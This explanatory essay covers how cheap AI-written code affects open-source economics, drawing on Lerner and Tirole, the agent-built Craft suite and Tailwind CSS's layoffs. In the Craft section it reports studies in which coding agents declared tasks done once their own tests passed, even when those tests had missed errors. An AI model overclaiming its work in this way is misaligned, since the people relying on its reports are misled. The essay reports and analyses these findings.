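# Cheap AI-written code and the economics of maintaining open-source software

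## How open source was paid for before coding agents

Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone use, read, change and share the code, usually without paying. Famous examples include the Linux operating system, the Apache web server and the Firefox browser. Small packages that do one job, such as compressing a file or checking an email address, are far more numerous. Programmers build these packages into larger programs, which then rely on them as dependencies. Zorz noted in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (2026) that open-source code sits inside phones, cars, cloud systems and AI platforms, and that most of its users never pay.

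Somebody still has to maintain the code. Around 2000, economists began to ask why skilled programmers would do this for nothing, and why companies would pay employees to help them. They found fairly good answers, but at a time when writing software was slow and expensive. Coding agents, AI systems that plan, write, test and revise code over many steps, have since made it far cheaper. Whether the economists' answers still hold depends on how much they relied on the earlier conditions.

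### Writing a library and keeping it working

Suppose a programmer writes a small library that converts typed dates, such as "3 March" or "03/04/25", into one standard form. She spends two weekends on the first version and publishes it under an open-source licence. Within a year, a few thousand programs depend on it. She is now its maintainer, the person who decides what goes into the official version and keeps it working.

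She spends her third weekend differently, dealing with requests from users. A user in Lisbon has sent a pull request, a proposed code change that a maintainer must accept or reject. Its forty lines add Portuguese month names and probably took an hour to write. She has to read it, run it, and notice that the Portuguese abbreviations for September and October are "set" and "out", so the library may start finding dates in ordinary English sentences. She also has to decide whether to maintain support for Portuguese dates for the next ten years, since the contributor will probably have moved on. Another user complains that "03/04/25" comes out as 3 April when it should be March 4. The library isn't at fault, because countries write dates in different orders, but somebody has to explain this and add a paragraph to the documentation. A third user has found that one very long, oddly formed date makes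 the library hang, which would let an attacker freeze any website that uses it. She has to fix that quickly and quietly, publish a new release and warn everyone who depends on the old one.

All of this is maintenance, which covers everything after the first version: review, fixes, security, releases, support and documentation. Writing the first version took her two weekends, and would have taken as long with one user or a million. Maintenance comes back every month and tends to grow with the number of users, because more users run the library in more odd settings and send in more requests. Part of it is review cost, the time a maintainer needs to judge one submission, which she spends whether she accepts the submission or rejects it. Economists who model open source now separate writing from maintenance. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models one cost for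 designing, building and testing a program and another for sharing it, which includes packaging, documentation and upkeep.

Lerner and Tirole found the same split in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), the starting point for much of this literature. In the four projects they looked at, the leaders wrote less and less code as the projects grew. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, soon spent his time coordinating the work, assessing contributions and settling disputes. At Apache, any significant change needed at least three "yes" votes and no veto from a small governing group. Lerner and Tirole thought this gatekeeping mattered a good deal to users. Nobody is liable for an open-source program the way a company is liable for software it sells, so the leaders' acceptance of a change serves as a certificate of its quality. On that view, much of the maintainer's value to the date library's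 users is her judgement about what to leave out.

Most of the work also fell on few people. Lerner and Tirole cite a survey of 3,149 projects in which more than three-quarters of the nearly 13,000 contributors had made only one contribution, while the most active tenth had written 72% of the code.

### Public goods and free riding

Economists call something a public good when nobody can keep others from using it and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Street lighting is an example. Bitzer and Schröder (2006), in *The Economics of Open Source Software Development*, explain why open source qualifies. Any program can run on a million machines without wearing out. Sellers of proprietary software use copyright and withhold the readable source code to exclude people who have not paid. Developers who release software under an open-source licence give up both means of exclusion.

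Public goods usually suffer from free riding. Each person who would benefit waits for somebody else to provide the good, so people produce too little of it, or none. A shared pasture can also be overgrazed. The programmer Eric Raymond argued in *The Inverse Commons* that software avoids this second problem, because use cannot wear it out and tends to make it more valuable as users add their own fixes and features.

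Any number of people can use open-source code without using it up, but a maintainer's time and attention are limited. If she spends an hour on Portuguese month names, she can't spend that hour on a security fault. The older economics of open source concentrated on the code rather than on the maintainer's time.

*Open Source Software* (Johnson, 2002) models free-riding formally. Each user who can program decides whether to work on an improvement that everyone will then enjoy, knowing only how much effort it would take them and how much they would benefit. Johnson showed that having more capable users doesn't necessarily make the work more likely to get done, because each user also has more reason to wait for someone else to do it.

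A simplified version with identical users, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma, shows why. Suppose *n* users would each gain *v* from a feature that any one of them could write at a cost *c*, where *c* is less than *v*. A user who writes it gets *v* − *c*. A user who waits gets *v* if someone else writes it and nothing otherwise. If each user waits with probability *q*, the two choices are equally attractive when *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*v*. The chance that nobody writes the feature is then *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*v*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). If the cost is half the benefit, the feature goes unwritten 25% of the time with two users, 46% with ten, and almost 50% with a very large number.

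If the cost of writing the feature falls from half the benefit to a tenth, the chance that none of the ten users writes it drops from 46% to about 8%. Free riding on the writing nearly disappears. But the average number of people who write the feature rises from 0.7 to 2.3, even though one version would be enough. Johnson (2001) had already concluded in *Economics of Open Source Software*, an earlier version of the paper, that both the amount of effort and its distribution among developers are generally inefficient. A lower cost of writing eases the first problem and can make the second worse. The model also leaves out the maintainer of the date library, for whom every surplus version is one more pull request to read.

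How a program is built can also affect whether developers contribute to it. Code is modular when it consists of parts that people can work on separately. In the model in *The Architecture of Participation* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006), modular code gives developers more reason to join a project and reduces free riding, because they can exchange pieces of work. In Johnson's model, whether modularity increases development depends on whether the pool of developers exceeds a critical size. When the browser company Netscape released part of its browser's code in 1998, the code was so entangled that outside developers made only about two dozen postings in the first year, according to Lerner and Tirole.

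### What contributors got out of it

Many people contributed anyway, and Lerner and Tirole explain this by rewards that came later. In their account, a programmer joins a project when its immediate and delayed benefits together outweigh the time it takes from a job or a degree. The immediate benefits are the use of the repaired program and any enjoyment of the work. The delayed benefits are job offers, shares in companies, access to investors and the regard of other programmers. Lerner and Tirole group these delayed benefits under the name "signalling incentive", since all of them depend on showing other people how good one is.

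They argue that the incentive to signal is stronger when the right audience can see the work, when effort makes a large difference to the result, and when the result reveals a lot about talent. Open source does well on all three. An outsider can see who wrote each piece, whether it worked and how hard the problem was, but can see almost none of that in a company's closed program.

The evidence partly supports this. The founders of Sun, Netscape and Red Hat had all made their names in open source, but a list of famous successes can't show how common such rewards were. *A Brief Survey of the Economics of Open Source Software* (Fershtman and Gandal, 2011) reports a study of the Apache project which found that people who contributed more did not earn higher wages, but people with a higher rank in the project did. Rank at Apache depended on the judgement of other members. If that pattern is general,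 employers paid more for contributors whom other members rated highly, but not for a larger number of contributions. Not everyone contributed for the sake of a career. In one survey that Fershtman and Gandal cite, 43% of programmers called peer recognition an important motive and 28% named identification with the community.

The signalling theory implies two opposing effects when code becomes easier to write. More people should contribute, because contributing takes less work. But each contribution should earn its author less reputation, because working code reveals less about its author once an agent could have produced it, and because effort makes less difference to the result. Lerner and Tirole were writing long before agents and did not draw this second conclusion, but it follows from their second and third conditions. Reputation would then have to come from something that agents don't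 make available to everyone, and the obvious candidate is standing within a project.

Lerner and Tirole's theory also explains some old gaps in open source. Easy interfaces, technical support and compatibility with older versions mostly help non-programmers, who won't admire the code. The signalling reward for such work is therefore small, and open-source projects were weak at it. Supporters of the programming language Perl set up an institute partly to get dull tasks such as documentation done. It failed, though Lerner and Tirole suspect that the personalities involved contributed. Much of maintenance is work of this kind, so the theory accounts well for why people write open-source code but less well for why they answer users' repetitive questions.

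The innovation researchers Eric von Hippel and Georg von Krogh argued in their 2003 "private-collective" model that contributors to open source get benefits that people who only use the code don't. Contributors learn by solving the problem, enjoy the work, feel a sense of ownership, and get code that fits their own needs exactly. If those benefits outweigh the effort, a person will contribute even though everyone else gets the result for free. An earlier study of Apache user support by Karim Lakhani and von Hippel fits this idea. People who answered other users' questions often learned something in doing so, which offset the effort of helping.

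Someone who has an agent write a fix still gets a working program but learns less, and perhaps enjoys the work less. Users also send fixes to the maintainer because they would otherwise have to reapply them after every new release. If an agent can do that in minutes, this reason mostly goes away. Athey and Ellison (2012) built their model on another motive, reciprocity, in which programmers who have used open-source software publish their own work in return. Reciprocity presumably requires them to know whose software they have used.

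These private rewards can also be too strong. Sacks (2021), in *Incentives for the Over-Provision of Public Goods*, showed in a model that rewards such as status reduce free riding but can lead people to contribute too much, because contributors get in one another's way. This looked like a refinement of the theory in 2021, but it matters in practice when contributing takes almost no effort.

### Firms that gave code away

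A company can profit from giving a program away, or from paying people to improve one that is already free, if that raises demand for something else it sells, which economists call a complement. Bitzer and Schröder list the usual complements: packaged versions that install easily, adaptation to a customer's needs, maintenance contracts, and round-the-clock support, which banks and hospitals need and volunteers don't offer. Red Hat made its money from Linux this way. Eric Allman, who wrote the mail program Sendmail, founded a company that sold enhancements and services for it and employed two engineers to work almost full time on the free version.

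Lerner and Tirole argue that releasing its own code benefits a company only if the extra profit on the complement exceeds the profit it gives up on the program. Release is therefore most attractive to a firm that is too small, or too far behind a rival, to earn much from the program anyway. They also note that a company that improves Linux improves it for its competitors, so free riding also arises among firms. They expected corporate subsidies to stay modest unless the beneficiaries formed a consortium and shared the cost.

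The effect of cheaper code depends on what a company sells alongside its free program. If it sells support or a guarantee that somebody will answer the phone at night, cheaper code lowers its costs but doesn't replace what it sells. If it sells code, such as a convenient add-on, customers may be able to make their own. The company also needs customers to find it, and traditionally they did so by using the free program.

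### The $8.8 trillion estimate

Products are normally valued by multiplying price by quantity, which gives zero for something free. *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, instead estimates what open-source software would cost to replace. According to The Decoder, the study combined two datasets, one covering open-source code inside companies' products and the other covering code on companies' websites. Its three most widely quoted figures all appear in The Stack's coverage. The study estimates that recreating widely used open-source software once would cost $4.15 billion, that the cost would be $8.8 trillion if each company using it had to recreate it separately, and that companies would need to spend 3.5 times more on software if open source didn't exist.

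The $4.15 billion is the supply-side value, the cost of rewriting the most widely used packages once. In Nagle's explanation, quoted in *Questioning the Value of Open Source Software* (Whitacre, 2024), open source still exists but somebody has deleted those packages. Programmers rewrite them and everyone shares the new copies. The $8.8 trillion is the demand-side value, which assumes no sharing, so every company that uses a package has to produce its own. The third figure is that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do today if open source did not exist.

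The first two figures differ by a factor of about 2,100, entirely because companies share the code instead of each writing it themselves. On these estimates, each dollar's worth of original writing saves companies about $2,100 worth of repeated writing.

The $8.8 trillion is a replacement cost that nobody would actually pay, since a company without a free web server would buy one or share one with others long before it wrote its own. The figure also depends heavily on a few inputs. According to Heise's *Harvard study*, packages in one programming language, Go, make up more than $5 trillion of the total. Python, the second most popular language on the code-hosting site GitHub, has a supply-side value of just $55 million, against $803 million for Go. Chad Whitacre, then at the software company Sentry, called the paper "fundamentally flawed" and noted that the Linux Foundation, which supports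 open-source projects, had sponsored the research. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* puts the cost of recreating the code at about $4.2 billion "depending on assumptions". The order of magnitude of the gap between the two figures is probably more reliable than either figure.

The study also found that about 5% of developers account for 96% of the demand-side value, so companies' savings depend on a small group of people.

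Both totals estimate the cost of writing code. If agents cut that cost by nine-tenths, the totals would fall to roughly $0.4 billion and $0.9 trillion, even though the same packages would still do the same work on the same machines. The totals also exclude the years of review, fixes and releases that follow, because the study counts only one rewrite.

### Five assumptions

The models differ on motives, but they and the projects they describe rely on many of the same assumptions. Five matter most, and cheap AI-written code bears on each of them.

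1. Writing code is the scarce input, so sharing it saves money. Fershtman and Gandal describe open source as pooled research and development: firms that did not share would each pay for the same testing, fixing and improving. The $8.8 trillion estimate is this assumption expressed in dollars. If writing becomes nearly free, the saving that remains is mostly a saving on maintenance.

2. The effort of preparing a contribution screens out careless contributors. None of the models builds this in, and open-source programmers mostly complained about the chores involved, because they kept useful fixes away. But a stranger who wanted to change the date library had to find the right file, understand it, write the change and test it. Whoever got that far usually cared about the result and knew something about the code. The maintainer got this filter for nothing.

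3. Use brings engagement, and engagement brings reward. Engagement here means direct contact between users and a project, such as reading its documentation, reporting faults or asking questions. Koren and colleagues list what has traditionally followed from it: reputation, job offers, consulting work and customers for paid extras. A download by itself pays nobody. The assumption holds as long as people who use a program also visit the place where it lives.

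4. Rebuilding a maintained project costs more than using it. This keeps users with a project even when they dislike its licence, its prices or its leader. It also gives force to copyleft, a licence condition under which changed versions, when passed on, must carry the same licence. A company that wants to avoid the condition can always write its own program from scratch, and for decades that was too expensive to be worth considering.

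5. People who find faults help to repair them. Raymond's argument that use improves software depends on it, and so does the common claim that open source gets its testing and fixing from thousands of users at once. It was never more than partly true. Lerner and Tirole cite an estimate from 1998 that for every person who contributed code, five others only reported errors. A bare report is still a help when it is accurate and when reading it takes less time than finding the fault would have taken.

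## The Craft suite: how far the cost of writing software has fallen

On 30 September 2026, a team of four using coding agents published PhotoCraft, a free, open-source image editor meant to do what Adobe Photoshop does. Within about a week they had started the eleven other programs in the Craft suite, aimed at products such as Illustrator, Premiere Pro, Word, Excel and AutoCAD. TechSpot's *Software is over* traces the project to the developer Brandon Thomas and his frustration with Adobe's cancellation fees. Neely (2026) points out in *When rebuilding software gets cheap* that for two decades the cost of rebuilding such products protected the companies that sold them, because rebuilding one took years of engineering and a team that few challengers could fund.

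### Twelve applications in twelve days

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) collected the suite's public records in *The Customer Is the Builder*. In 12 days the twelve projects received 11,760 commits, or saved changes to the code, and grew to 2,633,601 lines of Rust code, an average of about 220,000 lines a day. They also had 30,928 test functions, which check whether other code behaves as intended. At least 61% of the commits credit an AI, most often Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Every project has a file instructing AI agents to work on their own and ask a human only about licensing, publishing or secrets.

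These figures slightly overstate the speed. Several of the projects contain commits from before their public creation, and the four founders had help from outsiders, 876 of whom opened pull requests and 2,075 of whom filed bug reports or other requests. Malo and colleagues chose the suite because its development was unusually fast and visible, and they don't present it as typical.

ArtCraft, the company behind the suite, also promotes an AI image and video app called ArtCraft Studio, and its website, *Capable open source tools*, links to a pricing page. The company may therefore be using the free programs to attract customers to something else, as companies have long done.

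### Half ready

In its roadmaps, the team labels nine of the programs alpha and three pre-alpha, the usual terms for early test versions, and rates them a median of 50% ready for real work. The AutoCAD copy scores lowest, at 38%, and the Illustrator copy highest, at 62%. PhotoCraft's rating was 45% in mid-October. Popular AI (2026), in *ArtCraft review*, tried the programs that month and found that PhotoCraft could do real image editing, but judged the suite "not yet" a replacement for most professional users.

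*Freie KI-Nachbauten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports failures that explain the low scores: PhotoCraft missed 22 of its 25 performance targets, and Photoshop could not reliably open files saved by PhotoCraft. ArtCraft's *PhotoCraft* page advertises that PhotoCraft can open and save 134 of 135 real Photoshop files without changing a byte. But this test only covers files saved without edits, so it doesn't show whether PhotoCraft correctly saves the edited files that people would normally use it to produce.

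The amount of work remaining is harder to estimate. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports that the developer first projected roughly 100% parity with Adobe within a month, then said on the forum Hacker News that the project was not close to ready. The roadmap listed 2,300 to 4,100 agent-hours of work before full parity, where an agent-hour is one agent working for one hour. Fifty agents could complete even the higher figure in under four days. By mid-November the code had roughly doubled, to about 900,000 lines, according to Rupture Brief's *Coding Agents Wrote ArtCraft's First Code Before Outsiders Took Over* (2026). Yet in late November, Neely found that the project claimed about 76% of Photoshop's range of features and only 46% professional readiness, one point more than in October. The team sets these scores itself and may have become stricter as users reported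 faults. Still, if the scores are at all comparable, a shortage of code did not hold PhotoCraft back.

Much of the later work was fixing bugs. Rupture Brief summarises a December 2026 study by Dominik Sobania and Martin Briesch of the full history of 13 Craft programs up to 13 November. Agents wrote nearly all of the early code, but outsiders soon made most of the contributions. Bug fixes made up 30% to 40% of all commits and pull requests, up to twice the early share in 70 popular projects from 2014 to 2020. Sobania and Briesch take this as a sign that generated code needs more fixing.

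That is plausible, but there are other possible reasons. The seven programs that started first averaged about 300 commit authors each within six weeks, a number the older projects took about three years to reach, and a larger group of people finds more faults. The study identifies fixes partly by their labels, such as a title that begins with "fix:", so a change in labelling habits since 2014 could account for some of the gap. It also does not separate repairs made by people from repairs made by agents.

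Sobania and Briesch also concede that the suite is a special case, because it copies programs whose developers had already made many of the design decisions. The agents could imitate Photoshop, for example, while a team inventing a new kind of image editor would first have had to work out what to build.

### What building costs, term by term

Malo and colleagues set out what it costs an organisation to build its own software instead of buying it. Over a given number of months,

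*cost of building* = *B* + *V* + *M* + Σ(*h* + *m*) + *λF*

*B* is the cost of implementation (writing the program), *V* of verification (checking that it does what it should) and *M* of migration (such as moving old files and habits across). Each month adds hosting, *h*, and maintenance, *m*, and Σ sums these over the whole period. *F* is the cost of failures, and *λ* turns it into an expected cost that differs between customers, since a crash that annoys a hobbyist may lose an accountant a client. The cost of buying consists of the price, integration with other systems, administration and vendor lock-in. Building is the better choice if its total cost is lower, after allowing for things that are hard to price, such as convenience and trust.

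Malo and colleagues don't estimate these terms, but invented figures can show how they interact. Suppose a firm pays $15 a month for each of 40 people to use a screen recorder, or $21,600 over three years, and its other buying costs are negligible. The table shows what its own recorder might cost before and after a 39-fold fall in the cost of writing the code.

| Cost over three years | Before agents | With cheap writing |
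|---|---:|---:|
| Implementation | $30,000 | $770 |
| Verification | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Migration | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Hosting | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Maintenance | $7,200 | $7,200 |
| Expected failures | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $46,000 | $16,770 |

The firm should now build the software instead of subscribing. But implementation has fallen from 65% of the total to 5%, so making it cheaper still would hardly matter, and the decision depends on the other costs. If verification and maintenance turned out to cost twice as much for agent-written code, the total would be about $28,000 and the firm should keep its subscription.

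Implementation has become cheaper. The factor of 39 comes from Aider, a benchmark of 225 coding exercises. In December 2024 the cheapest run that solved at least 60% of them cost $186.50, and by August 2025 it cost $4.80. These prices cover running a model on exercises that are already specified and come with a way to check the answers. They don't include the time people spend deciding what they want.

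The evidence on verification is much less encouraging. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 consecutive requests drawn from real open-source projects, with each request building on the last. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% in chains. They declared a request done once their own tests passed, and when those tests had missed a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. When asked whether a piece of code was correct, the agents were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Completion in chains rose to 59% when the agents were told once that something was wrong and given one attempt to repair it, but that message has to come from someone or something other than the agent.

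Companies have run into the same problem. In a study of 718 firms, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that coding agents raised productivity in writing code, but reviewers then took longer, left more comments and sent more changes back for revision. The Craft suite seems to have avoided the delay by not having people read everything. PhotoCraft accepted 1,725 pull requests in one October week, about ten an hour, day and night. Thomas's account had accepted 99 of the 100 that Cornelißen sampled. The project has not publicly explained how it checks pull requests.

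The evidence on maintenance is mixed. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out the same later tasks twice, once on code that human developers had changed and once on code that the agents had changed. The agents' completion rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code, and 14 points lower when all the earlier tests also had to keep passing. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) studied popular open-source projects and found that the odds of an accepted pull request needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans in the same projects.

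However, agents do much of this extra repair themselves. In Barnett's data, 69.6% of the fixes to an agent's work came from the same agent. Agents can also take on chores people had put off for years. Balter (2026), in *AI made open source fun again*, describes reviving a 15-year-old WordPress plugin after agents took over the tedious work, though he advises maintainers to read every change and make the decisions themselves. So agents can reduce the work each repair takes while creating a need for more repairs, and nobody has yet measured which effect is larger over several years.

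Less is known about the remaining terms. Malo and colleagues treat hosting and migration as independent of how capable the agents are. That seems right for hosting, since a finished program uses the same computer whoever wrote it, but agents might well help with migration. The evidence on failure is mostly single cases. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a company that took over about 241,000 lines of code built with an agent. Testing before launch missed many of the defects, which appeared only under real use with real data, so *V* was underestimated and the difference appeared later in *m* and *F*.

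### More packages, more commits, few more releases

People are publishing more code, as we would expect if writing it has become cheaper everywhere. Malo and colleagues counted new packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python, and on crates.io, the equivalent for Rust.

| Average yearly growth in new packages | PyPI | crates.io |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before ChatGPT | 26% | 39% |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | 1% | 19% |
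| From February 2025, when coding agents arrived | 23% | 123% |

Rust's growth departs from its earlier pattern. Python's has only returned to about its rate before ChatGPT, so it is weaker evidence than the word "acceleration" suggests. Both increases remain when Malo and colleagues exclude packages that never got a second version. But the best-fitting turning point for Python is August 2024, before the agents arrived, while for Rust it is August 2025. Spam, registry rules and a changing population of developers could each have contributed to the increases.

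The number of commits that credit an AI tool has grown even faster. A search of GitHub found 16.46 million of them in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier, and 87% named Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The credit is optional, so the count misses many commits made with AI. In the company with the database problems, only two of the five developers added it. By 12 October, nearly all of the Craft founders' own commits to the first seven programs carried no trace of an agent, but the records don't show whether the founders had stopped using agents or only stopped crediting them. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) recounts that the Linux kernel project began asking contributors to declare AI help in January 2026 and dropped the request in October. Copies of a project repeat its commits, which can also inflate the count. Some of the twentyfold rise probably reflects changes in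 how developers label their commits, and the search can't separate that from new code.

AI tools have increased the amount of code developers write far more than the amount of software they release or people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to 180%. A Chinese summary of the paper, Huxiu's *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* (2026), gives the figures for developers using tools up to and including interactive agents: 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. A release can contain more than it used to, so the last figure may understate the gain. But Demirer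 and colleagues also found moderately more new apps across four app marketplaces, with no increase in total use.

They explain the pattern by a weak link. Software passes through human hands for review, integration and release, and those steps did not speed up. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula for combining two inputs, if both carry equal weight, that elasticity gives

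*output* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is what the AI contributes and *H* is human effort. Start with both at 1, so that output is 1 as well. Doubling *A* raises output by 21%. Raising *A* without limit, with *H* unchanged, raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are a simplification, but the lesson doesn't depend on them: while people still have to do part of the work and have no more time for it, more AI-written code soon stops adding finished software. The elasticity is also an estimate from tools in use up to early 2026, and it would rise if agents took over more of the checking.

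### Most organisations still buy

The US national accounts don't yet show cheaper coding changing what organisations spend on software, though it eventually should. Malo and colleagues report that in-house software fell from 14.0% of firms' software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. But the statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so the figures would not change if the same staff built twice as much. The data also end before the Craft suite began.

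Surveys suggest that some organisations are building software they would otherwise have bought. In mid-2026 the consulting firm McKinsey collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries, and 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one program or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. A single small feature was enough to count, and McKinsey did not ask how much money was involved or whether the replacement still worked a few months later. Among developers who told the website Stack Overflow that they build tools in-house, 18.6% said they were replacing a paid vendor, and far more were writing small scripts.

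These answers are compatible with the national accounts, because a company can skip a $500 add-on and still spend more on software than the year before. The cost equation also implies that narrow tools should be replaced first, since they need little checking and upkeep. Malo and colleagues found some support for this when they searched for open-source alternatives to 12 commercial products. All six alternatives they found to Screen Studio, a screen recorder, had appeared since February 2025.

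### Whether writing is still the scarce input

The first of the five assumptions was that sharing code saves money because writing it is the scarce input. Even on a sceptical reading, the Craft suite's numbers show that writing is no longer scarce when a program's behaviour is already settled and the code need only meet the standard of an early version. The scarce inputs are now judging what to build, checking the code and maintaining it for years.

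Sharing still saves money, but for a different reason: people who adopt an open-source program avoid most of the verification and maintenance they would have to take on if they built their own. They have never had to pay for writing the program. As Bleasel (2026) writes in *The value of open source*, "AI makes a copy cheaper, but a copy was never expensive." Suppose 1,000 companies use a library that costs $10,000 a year to check and maintain. If each had its own version, they would together spend $10 million a year, even if an agent had written every version for free. The $8.8 trillion estimate leaves out this yearly saving. The argument is weakest for very small packages, which need so little checking and maintenance that a private version may be cheaper.

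PhotoCraft shows how little a copy of the code is worth without upkeep. Two weeks after its release, it had more than 10,600 forks, which are separate copies that anyone may develop independently. Most seem to have been used only to send changes back to the original, and none had more than nine stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark. Cornelißen found only one fork with a recognisable direction of its own. It removed the AI features and usage tracking, and after eight days it was 2,077 commits behind the original.

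## Tailwind CSS: more users, less income

A shared program saves its users work only as long as somebody maintains it. Tailwind Labs, a small Canadian company, paid for the maintenance of Tailwind CSS, a free framework for styling web pages. In January 2026 the company laid off most of its engineers, although the framework was more widely used than ever.

CSS is the language that sets the colours, spacing and layout of a web page. Developers traditionally write CSS rules in a separate file. With Tailwind, they put short ready-made names into the page itself. For example, "bg-blue-500" gives a button a blue background, and "px-4" adds space at its sides. Scott (2026), in *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition*, cites a 2025 survey in which 51% of respondents used Tailwind, more than any other framework of its kind.

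### From free framework to paid components

Developers installed Tailwind for free. It has far more class names than anyone can remember, so they looked them up in the documentation on the company's website. There they also came across its paid product, now called Tailwind Plus, a collection of page templates and more than 500 ready-made components. Sales of that product helped pay the people who maintained the free framework.

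This worked well for several years. Sales of the components alone brought in over $2 million a year by 2020, according to PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs* (2026), and the company grew to eight people. But the business depended heavily on its website. Gooding's *Tailwind CSS Announces 75% Layoffs as LLMs Reshape OSS Business Models* (2026) quotes a podcast in which the founder, Adam Wathan, called the documentation "our entire distribution".

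It also depended on a steady supply of new customers, because each one paid only once. A lifetime licence cost $299 for one person or $979 for a team of up to 25, and included everything the company added later. In 2024 the company advertised engineering jobs at $250,000 to $300,000 a year. Paying one such engineer took the revenue from 840 to 1,000 new individual licences every year.

### The January 2026 figures

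In November 2025 a developer opened a pull request to add a plain-text version of the documentation for AI models to read. Wathan turned it down on 7 January, the day after the layoffs, and explained why in comments reproduced in *adamwathan commented on Jan 7, 2026* (Weichart, 2026). He wrote that traffic to the documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and revenue was "down close to 80%", even though Tailwind was "growing faster than it ever has". Three of the company's four engineers had lost their jobs because of what he called AI's "brutal impact" on the business.

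*How can Tailwind CSS be so popular yet still struggle with sustainability?* (Mensching, 2026) reports more than 30 million downloads a week at that point. By September, Wathan put the figure at over 110 million installs a week. These numbers exaggerate the growth in users because automated systems download the same package again many times a day, and coding agents have multiplied these runs. On his podcast, Wathan gave a more cautious estimate that Tailwind was about three times as popular as when its traffic peaked.

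Revenue fell slowly enough that he missed the decline. He told the entrepreneur Rob Walling, in the Startups for the Rest of Us interview *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*, that revenue had been dropping by roughly $15,000 a month and that each month had felt like the lowest point. When he plotted the trend at the end of 2025, he found that the company would be unable to pay its staff within six or seven months.

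The pull request would have made Tailwind more convenient for people who work with AI, but it would also have given them less reason to visit the website, the only place where the company could sell them anything. Wathan said in Tighten's *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding* that he hated how this set him against his own customers. Refusing the pull request probably didn't protect much traffic, though, because, as Gooding points out, AI models could already read the documentation by crawling the website.

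His comments spread widely, and companies that had ignored earlier requests for sponsorship now offered it. Google's AI Studio, the hosting company Vercel and the AI website builder Lovable signed up within two days of the layoffs. On 9 January, Mensching counted 70 old and new corporate sponsors, paying a combined total of almost $200,000 a month. Before the news, sponsorship had brought in about $1 million a year, according to PPC Land. The increased sponsorship covered the company's expenses, but Wathan doubted it would last, because many sponsors had joined during a burst of good publicity and such spending is easy to cut.

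On 9 September Tailwind Labs announced its sale, for an undisclosed sum, to Shopify, an e-commerce company that builds its own products with Tailwind. Wathan (2026), in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify*, promised that the framework would stay open source and that the same team would maintain it. Tailwind Labs stopped accepting new customers for Tailwind Plus and for ui.sh, a newer product meant to help AI tools produce better designs. Tailwind still has paid maintainers, but it no longer needs its documentation to attract paying customers.

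### How much of the fall AI explains

Wathan himself thinks AI is a big part of the explanation and not all of it. His figures allow a rough check. Revenue is the number of visits multiplied by the average revenue from each visit. With early 2023 set at 1, his numbers give

*0.20 (revenue) = 0.60 (visits) × 0.33 (revenue per visit)*

If revenue per visit had stayed at its early 2023 level, the loss of traffic would have cut revenue by 40%. Revenue fell by 80%, so revenue per visit must have fallen by about two-thirds. These figures are rough, and Walling remembered a fall in revenue of about 70%, which would mean that revenue per visit had halved. The people who stopped coming may also have been the most likely to buy, such as newcomers looking everything up. In that case, the lost traffic explains more of the fall than this calculation suggests. Still, fewer visits are unlikely to explain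 the whole fall in revenue.

AI could have caused both declines. Developers who ask an assistant how to centre a heading don't open the documentation, and those who ask it for a complete menu don't need to buy one. Wathan describes these as two problems on top of each other. Language models can write such menus because a menu made with Tailwind is a short piece of text and their training data includes many examples.

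But the second decline has at least two other plausible causes. One is free competition. PPC Land mentions shadcn/ui, which offers similar components built on Tailwind at no charge, and Wathan recalls that there were few such rivals when his sales peaked. Nuxt UI Pro, another set of paid components, became free after Vercel bought the company behind it. Vercel makes its money from hosting websites, so it can afford to give components away if they bring it customers, while Tailwind Labs had only its components to sell.

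The other cause is that Tailwind's paid components had a one-off price, and the pool of potential new buyers was shrinking. By 2023 most web developers had heard of Tailwind, and those who had already bought the components could visit the documentation every day without paying again. To see how much this matters, suppose a company signs up 1,000 customers in its first year, 500 in its second and 250 in its third, at $299 each. The table compares one-off sales with a yearly subscription at the same price, where either 60% or 30% of subscribers renew.

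| Year | New customers | One-off sales | Subscription, 60% renew | Subscription, 30% renew |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,000 | $299,000 | $299,000 | $299,000 |
| 2 | 500 | $150,000 | $329,000 | $239,000 |
| 3 | 250 | $75,000 | $272,000 | $147,000 |

One-off revenue falls by 75% in two years even without AI, because fewer people are left to sell to. Subscription revenue with a 60% renewal rate falls by 9%. Walling made a similar argument, that revenue from a yearly subscription would have fallen much more slowly. Wathan wasn't convinced. He said customers could have downloaded everything and cancelled, and those who switched to AI would have cancelled anyway, a scenario closer to the last column. He also thought fewer people would have bought in the first place, but conceded that selling subscriptions to teams from the start might have made a substantial difference.

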